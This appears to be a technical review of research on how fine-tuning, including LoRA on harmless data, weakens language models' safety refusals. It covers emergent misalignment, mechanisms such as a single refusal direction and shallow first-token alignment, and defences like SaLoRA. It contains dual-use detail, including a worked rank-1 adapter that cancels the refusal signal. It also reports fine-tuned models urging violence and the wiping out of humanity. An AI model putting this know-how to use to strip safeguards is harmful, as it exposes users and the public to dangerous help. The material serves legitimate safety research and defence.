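The most detailed evidence on benign fine-tuning comes from Cao and colleagues, who trained eight chat models on five ordinary datasets. They applied LoRA only to the attention matrices, with a rank of 16, an α of 32 and a learning rate of 0.0002. Each run had 200 steps of eight examples, or 1,600 examples in total. Code-Alpaca contains programming instructions, GSM8K contains school mathematics problems and MedQA contains medical exam questions. The table gives harmful-compliance rates, averaged over the three runs with each dataset.

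| Base model | Before | Alpaca | Dolly | Code-Alpaca | GSM8K | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7% | 46.9% | 45.2% | 38.9% | 0.3% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.1% | 25.6% | 28.3% | 28.4% | 3.0% | 2.5% |
| Ministral-8B | 24.3% | 65.7% | 49.5% | 82.5% | 23.7% | 24.4% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 7.3% | 20.6% | 14.1% | 14.5% | 5.0% | 3.0% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 1.0% | 23.0% | 38.2% | 9.0% | 28.4% | 0.3% |
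| Qwen3-14B | 1.4% | 20.6% | 16.1% | 19.7% | 1.3% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.7% | 19.3% | 15.2% | 19.2% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.1% | 17.0% | 19.0% | 15.3% | 0.7% | 0.4% |

The three instruction datasets weakened refusals in every model, while the mathematics and medical questions mostly did not. The exception is OLMo-2-13B, which complied with 28.4% of harmful requests after training on mathematics, so a customer can't assume that a narrow, technical dataset is safe. Support replies and other free-form answers are probably closer to Alpaca and Dolly than to mathematics problems, though none of these datasets came from a real customer.

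A low compliance rate before fine-tuning doesn't guarantee a low one afterwards. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B both started at 0.7%, but after fine-tuning on Alpaca, the Llama model complied more than twice as often as the Qwen model. The two largest models lost relatively little of their safety training, but both are Qwen models, so their size may not be the reason.

Much of the damage came early. Cao and colleagues tested one run of each kind at several points during training. Among the runs that ended at least 10 points above the base model, the rate had risen by a median of 9 points after 200 examples, 18 after 400 and 22 after all 1,600. Microsoft's advice to work up to hundreds or thousands of examples therefore covers the range where most of the loss occurs.

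A separate study, *HyperSafe* (2026), found losses of similar size. LoRA training raised the average rate of harmful responses from 1–5% to 19–31%, with the worst results for instruction-following and commonsense data. Benign fine-tuning can also have the opposite effect. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, ordinary LoRA training raised a small Llama model's refusal rate from 82% to 95%.

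*Skin-Deep* (2026) reports far greater damage. After LoRA training on ten harmless examples, all seven of its models complied with 94 to 100% of harmful requests, including Qwen-2.5-14B, which had complied with none before. These figures are hard to reconcile with the median rise of 9 points that Cao's team measured after 200 examples. *Skin-Deep* also reports that Llama-3.1-8B complied with 30% of harmful requests before any training, compared with 0.7% in Cao's tests, so its requests or its judge must be quite different. Until someone explains the gap, its figures are a poor guide to what a customer should expect.

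Less is known about models that reason in writing before they answer. Cao and colleagues turned reasoning off in the Qwen3 models that have it. They also tried DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which always reasons, but after training on the instruction datasets it almost never did. A change in its compliance rate could therefore have reflected the missing reasoning as well as a loss of refusals. Before fine-tuning, this model already complied with 44% of the harmful requests for which it finished its reasoning.

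### LoRA and full fine-tuning compared

In the experiments described earlier, LoRA with ordinary settings damaged a model's general abilities less than full fine-tuning did. The evidence conflicts on whether LoRA also damages refusals less.

Cao and colleagues also fully fine-tuned two of their models on the three instruction datasets. Llama-3.1-8B's harmful-compliance rate averaged 76% after full fine-tuning and 44% after LoRA. For Qwen3-8B, the averages were 52% and 27%. Both methods used the same number of steps and examples, and LoRA's learning rate was ten times that of full fine-tuning, in line with Thinking Machines' advice.

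The LoRA models may simply have learned less. Their adapters covered only the attention matrices, which Thinking Machines found clearly worse than adapting the MLPs, and the researchers didn't compare how well the two methods learned the training tasks. An adapter that changes a model very little will preserve its refusals, but it also won't teach the model much of the customer's task.

*Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (2024) found the opposite in LLaVA models, which answer questions about images. The models trained with LoRA complied with harmful requests more often than fully fine-tuned models that were about as helpful. The training data contained some harmful examples, and after the researchers removed them, the two methods gave similar results. The LoRA models may have learned more readily from those few examples. If so, LoRA could be the riskier method for a customer whose data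 contains harmful examples.

A fair test would train a model with each method until both had the same loss on held-out examples of the customer's task, then compare their refusals. This should be feasible, since the losses in the Baseten experiments were almost equal when both methods used good learning rates. The LLaVA result is the closest to such a test so far, and it gives no reason to expect LoRA to be safer at equal performance.

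### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code, and it began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It suggested violence as a way to make quick money, told users to electrocute themselves and argued for wiping out humanity. Betley's team called this emergent misalignment.

In the usual test for emergent misalignment, researchers ask a model eight innocent, open-ended questions many times, and a judge scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. None of the questions is a harmful request, so a model can fail the test and still refuse to explain how to build a bomb.

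Other researchers have since produced this misalignment by training models on wrong medical, financial and other advice. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced it in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct by training on risky financial advice, both with a single rank-1 adapter and with rank-32 adapters throughout the model. Choosing a low rank therefore doesn't prevent the problem.

Rao and colleagues also tested their models on StrongREJECT's harmful requests and found no strong evidence that refusals had weakened. They then tried to reverse the misalignment by training on safe financial advice. Forty examples seemed to be enough, and another round of risky advice didn't bring the problem back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and they could misalign the model again.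 Claims that a little good data cures emergent misalignment should therefore be checked for superficial differences between the datasets, such as answer length.

The broadest comparison so far comes from Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They trained adapters of rank 32 for eight open models on each of 13 faulty datasets. They then tested eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination, flattery and dangerous content, with 3,202 questions and tasks in total. They left out any that overlapped with the subject of the training data. If r is the rate of a behaviour before fine-tuning and r′ the rate after it, their measure is:

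shift = (r′ − r)/(1 − r)

If the rate rises from 20% to 60%, for example, the shift is 0.4/0.8, or 0.5. A shift of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model always behaves badly. The table shows the average shift across all the behaviours and datasets, as well as the changes in the shares of refusals and coherent answers and in the models' average score on three tests of general ability.

| Base model | Shift | Refusals (points) | Coherent answers (points) | General ability (points) |
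|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.3 | −23.0 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −4.1 | −11.1 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | −2.8 | −26.5 | +1.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +2.5 | −14.2 | +1.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | +3.8 | −16.7 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | −1.6 | −12.9 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.9 | −0.9 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.0 | −0.1 | +0.2 |

The share of refusals changed little, and it rose in some models that became more misaligned. This supports treating emergent misalignment separately from lost refusals, but the two can occur together. The test included requests for dangerous content, and the shift on those alone was 0.64 for Ministral-3-14B and 0.28 for Llama-3.3-70B.

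Fine-tuning affected the two newest models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, the least. Domingues and colleagues suggest that Qwen3.8's design limited what the adapters could change. Only 16 of its 64 layers use standard attention, and the adapters didn't cover the equivalent of attention in the other 48. This explanation is doubtful because the adapters covered the MLPs in all 64 layers, and most of the learning usually happens in MLP adapters. The result may not hold under other settings, since the study used one training run per dataset and the same low learning rate for every model.

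The control experiments are reassuring for most customers. Twelve of the 13 faulty datasets had a matching version with the same questions but good answers. Training on those versions caused almost no misalignment, so the misalignment came from the bad answers rather than the subject or format. A company whose examples contain many confident errors has more reason to worry.

The standard eight questions can miss misalignment. Averaged over the eight models, fine-tuning on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to them, but the broader test showed a shift of 0.18 in discrimination. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, confirm that the effect is broad but uneven across questions. They also looked for a learning schedule that would teach the narrow task equally well with less damage elsewhere, but didn't find a good one.

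### Lost safety or lost ability?

A fine-tuned model can fail a safety test because it can no longer write a sensible answer. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) argue that many studies overlook this. They also object that researchers often pick training settings arbitrarily, whereas a customer would choose the ones that work best for the task. They trained four small models with LoRA at ranks 16 and 64 for five epochs. For each model and dataset, they took the checkpoint with the highest task accuracy and tested it with 1,840 harmful requests. Llama Guard 3, a Meta model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, judged the responses.

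| Training data | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.4% | 5.1% | 27.0% | 6.8% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 11.2% | 6.9% | 8.5% | 7.0% |
| Science10k (science questions with reasoning) | 10.8% | 3.6% | 14.2% | 5.7% |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 17.1% | 7.8% | 5.2% | 7.1% |
| ARC (multiple-choice science) | 10.7% | 6.5% | 48.7% | 35.8% |

Most of the rates barely changed, and Qwen3-4B usually became safer. The two high rates after fine-tuning on ARC are largely a measurement error. The correct answer to every ARC question is a single letter, and the Qwen models learned to reply with a single letter even to harmful requests. Llama Guard marked many of these replies as unsafe, although a single letter gives no harmful help.

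For a model trained to pick from a list, Vishnubhotla and colleagues suggest rewriting the harmful requests as multiple-choice questions, so that the test matches how people will use the model. They also recommend always measuring how coherent the answers are. They used perplexity, which is high when another language model predicts a text poorly.

The results also depended on the choice of test. Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on GSM8K was safer than the base model on one set of harmful requests and less safe on another. A judge that checked for compliance generally flagged a larger share of responses than Llama Guard did, because a model can comply with a harmful request without saying anything dangerous.

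Harmfulness generally rose in the first one or two epochs and fell later, while task accuracy kept improving. Vishnubhotla and colleagues conclude that customers who train for the best accuracy will often end up with a safer model than short experiments suggest. But in the Baseten experiments, answers stopped improving after about two epochs. A customer who stops training then could deploy the model near its least safe point.

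These objections do little to weaken the results on harmful data. TamperBench excluded any model that had lost more than 10% of its general ability, and the worst results were still severe. Without that limit, some models scored as harmful after losing much of the ability that would make their answers useful. Lermen and colleagues' adapter left general ability intact, and a person read the answers. Qi and colleagues didn't report general ability after training, but their judge should rarely have given incoherent text its top score for harm.

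Loss of general ability is a more likely explanation for emergent misalignment in some models than in others. Domingues and colleagues excluded incoherent answers, so those can't explain the shifts, but some models produced so many that the remaining answers may not be typical. Ministral-3-14B, the most misaligned model, also lost the most general ability, so part of its shift could be simple mistakes. That explanation is much less likely for Llama-3.3-70B or Gemma-3-12B, whose abilities hardly changed.

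The results on harmless data withstand the objection about coherence better than the one about settings. Cao and colleagues labelled incoherent answers separately, and for the seven main models trained with LoRA, a second judge from a different model family agreed with the first on whether an answer complied in 98.7% of cases. Their results on mathematics mostly agree with Vishnubhotla's. Both teams found little change after training on GSM8K, apart from Cao's OLMo model and the improvement in Qwen3-4B. The large losses came after training on Alpaca, Dolly and Code-Alpaca, which have no simple accuracy score for choosing the best settings.

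Cao's team trained on each example only once. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on a cleaned version of Alpaca for five epochs, and its harmfulness fell as training went on. The rise in harmfulness that Cao's team measured after 1,600 examples is probably real, but a customer who trains on the same examples several times may see a smaller rise.

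## Why a small update can weaken refusals

An adapter can have a large effect even though it has under 1% as many values as the model it attaches to. The product BA is a full-sized matrix, so even a rank-1 adapter can change every weight in the matrices it covers. Refusing is also a small behaviour to change, because the first few words of a response usually determine whether the model refuses a harmful request or complies. Researchers have four main explanations for why fine-tuning changes the outcome so easily.

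### The first words of the answer

The probability of a whole harmful answer is the probability of its opening multiplied by the probability of the rest, given that opening. Suppose a pretrained-only model opens a harmful answer with probability 0.7 and then completes it with probability 0.9, for an overall probability of 0.63. Safety training could make the model look safe by reducing only the first probability, to 0.001. Any later training that raised that probability again would bring back most of the harmful answers.

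In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a model's answer. When they compared the pretrained-only and chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B on harmful answers, the two versions' probabilities differed mainly over those tokens. The pretrained-only Llama gave harmful answers to 68.6% of requests, but to only 2.1% when its answers had to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". When the chat version's answers had to begin with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, 42.1% were harmful.

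Fine-tuning on harmful answers changes the opening tokens most. The model initially gives these tokens a very low probability, so they have the highest loss and produce the largest gradients. With 100 harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat's harmful-compliance rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps and 87.9% after six. Qi and colleagues changed the loss to keep the probabilities of the first five tokens close to the original model's, while leaving later tokens much freer to change. With this loss, the same kind of training raised the rate only to 4.6%, which is good evidence that changes to the opening tokens are one cause of weakened refusals.

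The explanation works less well for harmless data. Answers in ordinary instruction datasets start straight away, and a model trained on them might learn to answer harmful requests like that too. But solutions to mathematics problems also start straight away, and training on those usually leaves refusals intact. The effect also depends on the base model. Training on summaries of conversations raised the Llama model's rate from 1.5% to 23.4%, but the Gemma model's only from 1.8% to 2.0%.

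Safety training can go deeper than this. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that training in stages reduced the probability of unsafe tokens much further into an answer. Between tokens 20 and 100, the effect was 2.7 times as large as with the standard method.

### A few directions inside the model

A direction here is a pattern in the list of numbers that one layer passes to the next. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that refusal depends largely on one such direction in each of 13 open chat models, the largest with 72 billion weights. A rank-1 update is enough to cancel a layer's response to one direction.

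Suppose that harmful requests add the pattern (0.6, 0.8) to a layer's input, and that the subject of the request lies along the perpendicular direction (0.8, −0.6). The layer's matrix W₀, with rows (3, 4) and (4, −3), turns the harm pattern into (5, 0) and the subject pattern into (0, 5). Later layers produce a refusal when the first number is large.

Adding an adapter with A = (0.6, 0.8), B = (−5, 0) and a scaling factor of 1 changes the weights from W₀ to W₀ + BA. BA has rows (−3, −4) and (0, 0), so W₀ + BA has rows (0, 0) and (4, −3). The harm pattern now gives (0, 0), while the subject pattern still gives (0, 5). A harmful request that contains both patterns has the input (1.4, 0.2). The adapter changes its output from (5, 5) to (0, 5), so later layers receive the subject of the request without the signal to refuse it.

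An update of this kind to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix can be stored as 8,192 values, about 0.05% of the number in the full matrix. Ordinary fine-tuning isn't designed to produce such an update, but even the smallest adapter could represent one.

Safety training itself seems to need few directions. *LoX* (2025) took the change that safety training had made to each weight matrix and kept only its strongest rank-1 pieces. Three pieces were enough to reduce the harmful-compliance rate to 0% in most of the models, and a Llama model trained on 65,600 safety examples needed six.

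*Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024) identifies the parts of Llama-2 chat models that matter for refusing and for little else. These parts make up about 3% of the model when counted by weights, or 2.5% when counted by ranks. With them removed, the models complied with most harmful requests but kept most of their general ability.

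Fine-tuning can apparently bypass a model's original refusal mechanism without changing it. Wei and colleagues froze the 67% of weights in Llama-2-7B-Chat that mattered most for safety, then trained the model on 100 examples from Alpaca. It failed to refuse 89% of harmful requests, compared with 94% without freezing. Freezing helped more with only ten examples, lowering the rate from 53% to 23%. The team counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a failure, so the rates probably overstate the harm, but the comparison between them is fair.

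Treating refusal as a single direction is also a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and found a different direction for each, although the safety-related directions were similar to one another. Removing directions left other components of refusal in place.

### Recognising harm without refusing it

A model that refuses less often may no longer distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, or it may still distinguish them internally but no longer act on the difference. Compliance rates look the same in both cases. Cao and colleagues tried to tell the two cases apart using 18 fully fine-tuned models and the 120 LoRA-trained models whose compliance rates were reported in the previous section.

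For each of the eight original models, the team trained linear probes on 864 requests, half of them harmful. A linear probe is a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of the numbers inside one layer and compares it with a threshold. The team then froze the probes and applied them to the fine-tuned models, using 576 new requests. Frozen probes test whether the information about harmfulness is still in its original form, whereas probes retrained on each fine-tuned model would show only that it is still somewhere inside.

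The team read each layer at the last token of the user's request and again a few tokens later, at the last token of the input. A chat model's input ends with fixed markers that signal the start of its answer, and the model computes the first word of its reply at the last marker.

To measure how well a probe separates the two kinds of request, the team used:

d′ = (average score of harmful requests − average score of harmless requests) / spread of the scores

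A fine-tuned model's share of the original separation is its d′ divided by the original model's d′. If d′ falls from 10 to 4, the share is 0.4. The table gives the median share for the 84 models whose harmful-compliance rate rose by at least 10 points ("weakened") and for the 54 others ("kept").

| Probe | End of request, weakened | End of request, kept | Before the answer, weakened | Before the answer, kept |
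|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness, frozen | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| Harmfulness, retrained on each model | 1.03 | 1.02 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Harmfulness, frozen, requests from other sources | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Request length, frozen | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.72 |

Fine-tuning barely affected the frozen probes' performance at the end of the request. In all 138 models, including a version of Ministral-8B that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests, the probes ranked a random harmful request above a random harmless one at least 99.8% of the time.

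Just before the answer, the activations for harmful requests had moved towards those for harmless requests, which had stayed in place. At that point, probes using the original threshold missed a median of 39% of harmful requests in the weakened models, compared with at most 3% at the end of the request. The more the separation shrank, the more the compliance rate rose (rank correlation −0.87).

The same pattern held for individual requests. On a scale where 0 is the original model's average for harmless requests and 1 is its average for harmful ones, the harmful requests that weakened models complied with were still at 0.95 at the end of the request. Just before the answer, they were at 0.39, while the harmful requests the models refused were at 0.62.

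These results are strong evidence that benign fine-tuning leaves a model able to recognize harm but makes that recognition less likely to lead to refusal. A customer's model may therefore begin to explain how to rob a bank even though the request is still represented as harmful in its activations.

Some of the change before the answer is unrelated to safety. A probe for request length also got worse there (last row of the table), but its decline matched the loss of refusals much less closely. The retrained probes recovered part of the separation, so some of the information had only changed form. The near-perfect results at the end of the request also depend partly on the test data, because the harmful and harmless requests came from different collections and differed in style. The probes were less accurate on requests from other sources, even with the original models.

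Probes can find information in a model that the model may not use. Cao and colleagues don't claim that the shift before the answer causes the compliance. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested for a cause more directly by copying activations from a safety-trained Llama-3.1-8B into a version fine-tuned on 100 Alpaca examples. Copying the last layer's activations at the start of the answer restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusal words.

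This result is weaker evidence than it seems, because after the last layer the model only converts the numbers into token probabilities. Copying those numbers would therefore restore the first word wherever the fault began. Cao's probes suggest that the fault begins earlier, since they detected the shift by the middle layers in five of the eight models. More convincingly, Guo and colleagues found that training on ten safety examples brought the harmful-compliance rate back to 0%, which is easier to explain if the model had kept most of what it needed to refuse.

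*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports a similar gap in models without further fine-tuning. Internal signs of harm became clearer as a model wrote more of a harmful answer, but they appeared mainly when the researchers inserted the markers that normally begin an answer.

### A return to pretraining behaviour

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) give a more general reason why safety training is easy to undo. They argue that models are "elastic", meaning that further training tends to return them to the behaviour they learned in pretraining, because pretraining used far more data than safety training did.

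Their theory treats a language model as a program for compressing text, since predicting text well and compressing it well are mathematically equivalent. Let D₁ be the amount of pretraining data and D₂ the amount of safety data. When a little new data disturbs the model, its fit to the two datasets worsens by Δ₁ and Δ₂, and the theory predicts roughly that:

D₁ × Δ₁ = D₂ × Δ₂

If D₁ is 10,000 times D₂, the fit to the safety data worsens 10,000 times as much as the fit to D₁. The paper compares this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force pulls on both and the weaker one stretches further.

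In one experiment, the researchers saved three successive versions of a model during fine-tuning. Training later versions on the answers of earlier ones gave a lower loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, though some differences were tiny. In another experiment, they trained Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers and then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models trained on the largest number of safe answers lost their safety fastest. Safety initially fell faster in larger models and in those with more pretraining.

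The theory assumes that the model learns from all the data together, but a provider finishes pretraining and safety training before a customer starts fine-tuning. During fine-tuning, the gradients come only from the customer's examples, so no spring-like force pulls the model back. The safety experiment also used unsafe answers, which would weaken refusals under any of the explanations, and it doesn't show that harmless data has the same effect.

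Results on harmless data don't fit the elasticity theory well. The theory would predict some loss of refusals from almost any new dataset, but most of Cao's models still refused harmful requests after training on mathematics or medical questions. It would also predict larger losses in larger models, but among the Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion weights, the larger ones complied with harmful requests less often after training on Alpaca. Those models didn't all receive the same safety training, so the comparison is only suggestive.

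### Harmless examples that act like harmful ones

Some harmless examples may change the weights in much the same way as harmful ones. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, measure this for each example. They trained one copy of a model on harmful answers and another to prefer safe answers. Subtracting the original weights from each copy's weights gave a "danger" direction and a "safety" direction. These are patterns of change across the weights, whereas the refusal directions are patterns in the numbers passing between layers.

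They then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 harmless examples from Dolly and tracked how far its weights moved along each direction. Movement in the danger direction grew throughout training, while movement in the safety direction stayed near zero. The model's average safety score, assigned by a separate scoring model, fell from about 5 to below 1. Most of that fall came late, after much of the movement had happened. The same movement in the danger direction appeared in two Llama models and with the Alpaca dataset.

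To score a single example, the team computes the weight change ΔW that one training step on it would cause. For each adapted matrix, the score is:

cos(ΔW, danger direction) − cos(ΔW, safety direction)

Here cos is the cosine similarity used earlier to identify intruder dimensions. If the two similarities are 0.05 and −0.01, the matrix contributes 0.06. The example's total is the sum of these contributions over all adapted matrices, and a higher total means more risk.

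The researchers tested the scores by sorting each dataset from highest to lowest risk, taking five groups of 1,000 examples across that range, and training a new adapter on each group. The table gives the harmful-compliance rates for Dolly.

| Risk group | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 71.3% | 79.8% | 45.3% |
| Second | 29.5% | 57.3% | 14.7% |
| Third | 10.2% | 37.5% | 5.5% |
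| Fourth | 7.3% | 5.3% | 2.6% |
| Lowest | 2.6% | 4.7% | 0.4% |

The choice of examples matters, even within one harmless dataset. Across both datasets and two versions of the danger direction, the rates fell in the predicted order in 10 of 12 tests. Scores from Qwen3-8B also worked for larger Qwen models and for Llama-3.1-8B, so the risk depends partly on the examples and not only on the model.

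The "danger direction" may be less specific to harm than its name suggests. It comes from training on answers to harmful requests, and training on any direct answers might move the weights partly the same way. A third direction, from training on harmless answers, would show how much of the drift is specific to harm. The scores also depend on the starting weights used in the calculation. When Wang and colleagues used weights at which safety was less sensitive to small changes, the rate for the highest-risk group fell from 71.3% to 38.4%.

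Other evidence suggests that avoiding risky examples isn't always enough. Guo and colleagues used two older scoring methods to pick the 100 Alpaca examples least similar in their effect to harmful ones. Full fine-tuning on these still raised the harmful-compliance rate of three versions of Llama-3.1-8B to between 53% and 71%, compared with 63% to 83% for random examples. The older methods may be worse at finding safe examples. The training was also harsh, since 100 random examples lowered the ordinary version's MMLU score by about 14 points. Wang's team used small adapters, which may have made the differences between examples clearer.

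### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Rank | Data | Number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training acts on the first words | A low rank should be enough | Answers with openings very unlike a refusal do most damage | Most damage comes within a few steps |
| Refusal depends on few directions | Even rank 1 can be enough | Any data that disturbs those directions does damage | No clear prediction |
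| Elasticity | No clear prediction | Content matters little | Damage is fast at first, then slows |
| Harmless examples act like harmful ones | No clear prediction | Content matters greatly | Damage builds up as the weights drift |

The first two explanations are compatible with each other and with Cao's results. A few directions may carry the signal from the recognition of harm to the first word of a refusal, and Wang's explanation could account for which examples disturb that signal. The elasticity explanation conflicts with Wang's on how much the content of the data matters, and the evidence so far supports Wang's explanation.

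It is less clear how many steps it takes to weaken refusals. Most of the damage came early in Cao's runs that ended with weakened refusals, as elasticity predicts, but late in Wang's main run. Cao's learning rate was 40 times as high, so the slow early phase in Wang's run may correspond to the first few steps of Cao's. In both studies, the internal change came before most of the change in behaviour. After 25 steps, Cao's weakened models retained 0.50 of the separation just before the answer, close to the final 0.45, but compliance had risen by less than half of its eventual increase. None of the explanations predicts that harmfulness would rise for an epoch or two and then fall, as Vishnubhotla and colleagues saw in longer training.

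There is little evidence on how a LoRA adapter's rank affects safety. *SPQR* (2025) tested ranks 4, 8 and 16 and found that safety fell more at higher ranks, but it tested image generators. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) found that rank made only a slight difference in a language model, but it used LoRA to add safety rather than remove it.

Guo and colleagues compared rank-32 LoRA with full fine-tuning. After training on 100 Alpaca examples, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 2.4% of harmful requests under LoRA and 75.4% under full fine-tuning. After 5,000 examples, the rates were 44.8% and 71.2%. LoRA's learning rate was only four times that of full fine-tuning, well below the usual ratio of about ten, so the adapters may have learned less at first. Even if limiting the rank helps, LoRA's advantage was considerably smaller at 5,000 examples, a normal size for a customer's dataset.

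## Keeping a fine-tuned model safe

A provider or customer can protect a model's refusals by checking the training data, changing the training method, correcting the finished adapter, testing the model before release, or filtering its answers. Hosted services apply some of these safeguards automatically, but a customer who trains an open model has to add them all.

### Screening the training data

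Before training starts, Microsoft checks a customer's examples for violence, sexual content, hate or unfairness, and self-harm, according to its *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*. If it finds any of these above a set severity level, the job fails, the customer isn't charged, and an error message names the categories. Customers can't change the severity levels. The guide covers GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4, but doesn't specify whether the open models that Foundry now offers go through the same checks.

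OpenAI has a similar check. *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on its developer forum, quotes the error message for a file with "too many examples" that violate its usage policies. This wording suggests that a file with a few violations might pass, which could matter because ten harmful examples were enough to remove most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals in 2023.

Stricter screening would block more legitimate work. The customer who started the forum thread had run the file through OpenAI's moderation model at a very strict setting, which flagged nothing. The same file had also been accepted for training GPT-3.5. This is one customer's account, and outsiders can't check the file. *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI* (Ayala, 2025), a question on Microsoft's help site, describes a clearer case. Ayala's organisation was building a classifier, and the training job failed because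 some examples were violent. The organisation had permission to adjust the filters on its deployed models, but this didn't change the check on training data. Removing the violent examples would have defeated the purpose of the classifier.

Screening does little to stop harmless data from weakening refusals. Alpaca and Dolly contain almost nothing for a filter to remove, yet training on them made every model in Cao's main experiments comply with more harmful requests. Bad financial advice and insecure code can cause emergent misalignment, and neither falls under Microsoft's four categories. A provider could also rank harmless examples with the risk scores that Wang's team developed. But the riskiest examples might be the ones that teach the customer's task, and Wang's experiments don't establish how much quality a customer would lose by dropping them.

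### Adding safety examples

The easiest protection for a customer to add is probably to mix safety examples, which pair harmful requests with refusals, into the training data. If the model starts to comply with such requests, its loss on these examples rises and the gradient pushes it back towards refusing. Guo's team needed only ten safety examples to restore a model's refusals after training on 100 Alpaca examples.

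Safety examples work less well when some of the customer's data is harmful. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, published in May 2026, tested a method called Lisa, which alternates between training on the customer's data and training on safety examples. The customer's task was to judge whether film reviews were positive, and the researchers mixed 200 harmful examples into 2,000 ordinary ones. A Llama model with 3 billion weights gave harmful answers to 89.0% of test requests after 20 epochs of ordinary training, compared with 78.5% with Lisa. For a Qwen model, Lisa lowered the rate from 90.0% to 77.5%.

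Lisa didn't reduce task accuracy, but this test could hardly have detected a reduction. Both models scored 53% on the film reviews after ordinary training, and guessing between two answers would give about 50%, so they had barely learned the task.

Too many safety examples could also make a model refuse harmless requests. XSTest, one of the test sets that Vishnubhotla and colleagues drew on, contains 250 safe requests that resemble unsafe ones and 200 unsafe requests. A customer who adds safety examples can use XSTest to check whether the model still answers the safe requests and refuses the unsafe ones.

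### SaLoRA

Another approach is to stop the adapter from changing the parts of a layer's output that matter for refusals. Li, Si and colleagues (2025), in *SaLoRA*, do this with a fixed matrix, C, placed after the adapter. They run about 300 harmful requests with safe responses through the original model and record each layer's output. Singular value decomposition then gives the 32 strongest directions in those outputs, which become the columns of a matrix U. The fixed matrix is:

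C = I − UUᵀ

I is the identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged. UUᵀ picks out the part of the adapter's output that lies along the 32 safety directions, so C removes that part and keeps the rest. Leaving out the scaling factor, the layer computes:

h = W₀x + C(BA − B₀A₀)x

A₀ and B₀ are the starting values of A and B. Subtracting their product makes the model behave exactly like the base model at the start of training.

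The earlier example shows the effect of C. The layer turned a harmful request into (5, 5), and the adapter's column B = (−5, 0) reduced the first number, the refusal signal, to zero. If U is (1, 0), C has rows (0, 0) and (0, 1), so CB is (0, 0) and the harmful change disappears. If training had instead produced B = (−5, 2), CB would be (0, 2) and the layer would output (5, 7), which keeps both the refusal signal and the adapter's change to the second number.

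C protects the layer's output only for a given input. Adapters in earlier layers can still change the input to W₀, and later layers may turn a permitted change into one that affects refusals. The 32 directions may also include some unrelated to safety, because the method selects the strongest patterns in responses to harmful requests without comparing them with responses to harmless ones. Any pattern common to all text would then be blocked for the customer's task too.

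This restriction makes training harder. With LoRA's usual starting values, SaLoRA performed worse than LoRA on commonsense questions. Li and colleagues fixed this by calculating the starting matrices, A₀ and B₀, from the base weights and a sample of the customer's data. Calculating C and the starting matrices took about seven minutes, compared with three hours for training. After training, the program multiplies C into B, so the server doesn't need to store C separately. The file is twice the size of an ordinary adapter because it also includes the starting matrices.

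The researchers trained four chat models on Alpaca for one epoch. For rank-16 adapters, the table gives the percentage of responses to harmful requests that Llama Guard 3 marked as unsafe. The reminder method adds to each request an instruction to answer responsibly.

| Version | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.4 | 47.8 |
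| LoRA | 23.7 | 15.7 | 11.7 | 82.5 |
| LoRA with reminder | 11.7 | 7.8 | 10.3 | 79.6 |
| SaLoRA | 3.5 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 31.7 |
| SaLoRA with reminder | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.0 | 15.7 |

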